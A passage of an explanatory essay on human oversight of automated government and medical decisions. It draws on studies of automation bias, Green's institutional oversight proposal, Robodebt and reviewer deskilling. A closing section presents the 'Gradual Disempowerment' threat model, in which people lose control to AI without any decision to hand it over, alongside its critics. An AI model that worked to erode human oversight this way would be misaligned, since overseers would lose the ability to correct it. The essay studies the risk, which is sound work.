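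The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than simply waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more followed its wrong suggestions more often, which is a reason not to choose a design by asking staff which one they like. The study took each participant about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether the benefit fades once the extra step becomes routine.

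Bad advice can still mislead people who commit to an answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images, saw an AI system's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points. Nobody in this comparison saw the feedback from the start, so the figures do not show how much answering first protected participants from bad advice.

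### More time, second readers and written reasons

Deciding first also eliminates most of the time savings expected from the software. At 12 minutes a file, the official's 200 daily files would take 40 hours, so the agency would need more than five officials instead of one. If it capped her caseload at 37 files a day without hiring anyone, another 163 applicants would join the queue every day.

The evidence that time matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular cap. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major errors in 10 percent of cases at normal speed and about 27 percent at double speed. The study was small and did not involve AI, but it suggests that a quota can increase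 errors by making reviewers work faster.

A cap also has to protect the hours it assumes the official will spend reading files. If meetings and telephone calls take two and a half hours of her day, she can read 25 files, not 37. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops whose participants wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a chance to talk to other reviewers. Both take time that a count of finished files does not include.

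A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses. *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) reviewed studies of breast screening. When two people read each image and a third opinion settled disagreements, clinics found roughly 8 percent more cancers and called back about 6 percent fewer women than with a single reader. If two reviewers each catch 40 percent of wrong outputs independently, together they catch 64 percent. If neither has a bank statement needed to spot the errors, they will miss the same ones and may together still catch only 40 percent. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may defer to it as well as to the system.

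Double reading roughly doubles the work, but an organisation can reserve it for selected cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women in which software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two. Radiologists using the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under ordinary double reading in a group of the same size, and did 44 percent fewer readings. They also saw the software's marks on the images, so the choice of cases alone does not explain the result.

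The software can be the second reader, checking a judgment a person has already made. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, which concerns collapsed lungs, warns that correct alerts help junior doctors most but that wrong ones can also harm them most. This saves little labour, but doctors stay in practice because they still make the original judgment.

Requiring written reasons for agreement takes fewer resources. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists asking people to explain why they accept or reject an output as one of the methods that reduce overreliance. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors from following automation when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Each reason should therefore cite something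 in the file, such as the balance on a bank statement, and someone should check a sample of the reasons against the documents.

These changes can restore some effective authority, but they are expensive and none comes close to catching every error. Paying people to decide for themselves had a similarly limited effect in Holstein and colleagues' experiment.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

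Green reached his pessimistic conclusion about human oversight by comparing 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty of the 41 texts restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that each group of policies relies on something people cannot reliably do. Restricting solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Policies that call for meaningful input depend on reviewers being free to disagree, understanding the system and weighing all the relevant information. Green replies that people often make decisions worse when they use this freedom, that explanations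 can increase their trust in wrong outputs, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

Green also objects that the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is then not a sufficient defence for using it.

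A reviewer also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

The evidence does not quite support the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, and Green acknowledges that the call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores. His best reason for doubt is that an agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. This reason is weaker when the reviewer has information the system lacks, as an official does after phoning an employer.

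His complaint about legitimacy would apply even if reviewers were excellent. A Dutch caseworker who caught every arithmetic mistake would still have demanded €9,000 under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green would neither remove human oversight and let algorithms run alone nor ban them from government. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions:

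1. The agency rules out uses that would be unjust however accurate the system was. Green puts facial recognition by the police in this category.
2. It considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and conflicting goals that no rule can settle in advance.
3. It tests whether the system is accurate and fair at this particular task, and opens the code, training data and development process to scrutiny. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence.
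4. If people will work with the system, researchers test the combination, first on members of the public and then on practitioners. The agency goes ahead only if people can do the oversight expected of them and decisions improve.
5. The agency plans how to monitor its staff's use of the system after adoption.
6. It publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the system goes into use.

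The answers to the second and third steps suggest who should decide:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| System not trustworthy | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| System trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where the table says "mainly or only people", Green would let the algorithm contribute only if rigorous research showed a benefit.

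Robodebt belongs in the top left. Calculating a debt takes little discretion once someone knows what a person earned each fortnight, but averaging was an unreliable way to find out. Comparing a hundred averaged debts with payslips would have exposed the problem at the third step. The Dutch fraud label belongs on the right because it required a judgment about intent.

No single option suits the official's decision about emergency payments, because it has two parts. She checks whether an applicant's income is below a limit, which is a matter of fact, and judges whether the family's circumstances justify an exception. The agency could automate the income check and leave exceptions to her. A single score from 0 to 100 combines the two parts, which makes it hard to tell which one she is reviewing.

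### Who checks the institution

The approving body's consent can also become a formality. Australian ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a paper that left out income averaging, and officials later misled the Ombudsman. Publishing an account of the scheme would have let welfare lawyers object earlier, but only if the account had been honest. Democratic approval might not have helped in the Netherlands either, because Parliament had considered a general hardship clause and not adopted one.

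For local governments, Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how its final rule responds to them. He admits that getting the public to participate properly is still "an open challenge".

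Unlike the official with 200 scores, a council can spend months on one system and hear from opponents about what the agency omitted. But if it approves a bad system, the mistake affects every applicant, and councillors who are already counting on the savings may not want to find fault. An investigator should therefore ask the same questions about the council's power, time and incentives as about the official's.

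It also needs evidence selected by someone other than the agency. An outside auditor could draw random samples of decisions and have the power to suspend the system. Tracking overrides for racial disparities, as Green suggests, is useful, but the auditor would also need to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. Someone would have to check the auditor's work too, and open records make that easier because journalists, claimants and courts can examine it without the agency's permission.

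### When overriding the system makes decisions worse

Even a reviewer with real authority may use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants.

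The same pattern appears outside courts. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Adding a person tended to improve results where people judged better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI judged better.

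AI can be much more accurate than human experts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system on difficult published medical cases, where it had to choose questions and tests before giving a diagnosis. It diagnosed about 80 percent of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 percent. The doctors could not consult colleagues or search for information, though they normally would, so the gap overstates what a patient would lose by seeing a doctor instead. Still, letting such doctors freely overrule the system would probably increase a hospital's diagnostic errors.

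Sometimes it is better to divide cases between people and an automated system than to have a person review them all. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although the predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists. They concluded that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance. This works if the hospital can tell in advance which cases to give to each. The hospital must also acknowledge that the AI decides some cases without a person.

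### What a measure of accuracy leaves out

A researcher needs a standard for calling an override a mistake. In studies of bail and sentencing, the standard is usually whether the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, but a judge may have a legitimate reason to care about something else.

Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2021) reports that the scores changed sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, and that judges relied on them less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had high scores. Those overrides were errors if judged only as predictions, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame.

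Lawyers and philosophers use "individual justice" to mean deciding a case on its own circumstances, including those that no rule anticipated. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. A more accurate forecast of reoffending does not settle how much a 19-year-old deserves to be punished. A judge, unlike a score, can also be held accountable for the sentence.

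The reply justifies fewer overrides than its supporters might like. A judge who detains someone because she misjudges the risk of flight has made an ordinary mistake, and calling it individual justice does not help the person detained. The reply also does not justify review by someone who considers nothing, because a signature alone provides neither mercy nor an explanation. It would help to require reviewers to record whether they think the prediction is wrong or accept it but have another reason to decide differently. An auditor could then compare the first kind of override with what happened and check whether the law allows the reason given for the second.

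### Automating openly

When a decision depends on facts that a system can establish reliably, open automation can be better than a review that is only a formality. It is fast, it treats identical records identically, and applicants know that they are contesting an automated decision. It also frees staff for the cases that need them. If 5 percent of the 180 applicants whose files the official leaves unread appealed, she would have nine files a day to examine, which would take her less than two hours.

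The weakness of relying on appeals is that most people do not appeal. Suppose software issues 10,000 refusals and 500 are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants appeals and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 40 errors. A reviewer who caught only 20 percent of the errors would have corrected 100. Green objects to relying on a right to human intervention partly for this reason.

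To give people a strong right of appeal, the agency should therefore state in its notice that software made the decision and which facts it used, and it should delay recovering money until it has heard the appeal. The person who hears the appeal must be free to reject the system's criteria, whereas the criteria of Australia's aged-care tool may bind its reviewers.

One advantage of software over a hundred inconsistent officials is that it repeats its mistakes, so when an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the agency can search for everyone else the rule affected. In the example, the 40 successful appeals might lead the agency to most of the other 460 people. Robodebt's managers had that opportunity each time a tribunal rejected averaging, but they corrected only that case. The law would have to require the search, and the agency would still need to check a random sample of refusals for errors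 that nobody had appealed.

### Keeping the system out

The case for no automation is strongest where the decision depends on judgment, a mistake is hard to undo and nobody has shown that reviewers can catch the system's errors. An official deciding whether a parent meant to cheat should probably not see a fraud score, since the score is weak evidence of intent and may bias how she reads the file.

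Without automation, decisions are slower and less consistent. Before Robodebt, Australian officers left most income mismatches unexamined. Prejudice may also be harder to find without a common record of decisions. Green notes that an agency that rejects a particular algorithm need not keep its old methods. Software could still collect the documents, check the arithmetic or flag a missing payslip without recommending a result.

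An agency that waits can adopt a better system later, but one that automates and lets its experienced staff go may find it much harder to change back.

### When reviewers lose the skill to check

Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that people who only supervise a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this among doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After they had got used to AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The clinics did not assign patients to these periods at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

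*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* suggests that a doctor who hands over the work of reaching a diagnosis may later also stop judging whether the system's reasoning is good enough. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

Reviewers' loss of skill can cancel out an improvement in the software. A system might make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, with reviewers who catch 60 percent of them, so 20 get through. If a better version makes only 30 errors, but the reviewers are by then out of practice and catch 20 percent, 24 get through. The reviewers had good reason to trust the system more at every stage, because it was improving.

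An agency can slow the decline in reviewers' skill by having them decide some complete files each week without seeing the system's output. This takes time, and it becomes harder to justify as the system improves relative to the reviewers, because those applicants may get worse decisions. Using closed cases avoids this problem but gives reviewers less reason to care about the answer.

### How control can pass without a decision to transfer it

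*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from single offices to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. States need citizens to work and pay taxes, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions can function without people and have less reason to look after them.

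This can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Politicians still pass the laws, but AI systems advise them on what to pass, write the text and interpret it afterwards. Oversight boards still meet but control little. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the AI agent's probability of being informed (e) keeps rising and the human principal's (E) keeps falling, while the human keeps formal authority.

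Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight as one remedy but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more an organisation could gain by letting AI decide, the more reason it has to evade the rule, and a country that enforces the rule strictly may fall behind one that does not. They believe this process could permanently disempower humanity and possibly lead to its extinction.

The critical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary people could lose influence but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems do what their owners want, the few people who control governments and AI companies can ask those systems for honest advice, see the danger and coordinate to avoid it. The post therefore considers extreme concentration of power among humans more likely. It also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because well-aligned systems could be less selfish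 and more competent than people. It expects that a problem that develops slowly would leave time for correction.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory on sociological grounds for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance. The public scandals lend this criticism some support, since claimants took Robodebt to court, Dutch judges eventually reversed themselves, and Australian senators voted to restore the aged-care override.

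However, resistance was slow. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Dutch department applied its strict reading for ten. Resistance also depended on people who could use payslips or knowledge of the law to prove that a result was wrong. Correction will be harder where only another AI system can follow the reasoning. The critics' reply is therefore most convincing for simple errors that victims can recognise, and less convincing for tax rulings or medical judgments that few people can still assess unaided.

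The larger forecast depends on guesses about competition, politics and how well developers align AI, and evidence from present-day offices cannot settle it. The narrower claim, that officials can lose control of a decision while keeping the power to make it, does not depend on those guesses. If AI becomes the better judge of a matter reserved for people, a legislature can transfer the decision openly, set conditions and keep a way to take it back. Taking it back will be possible only if the agency still employs people who can do the work.
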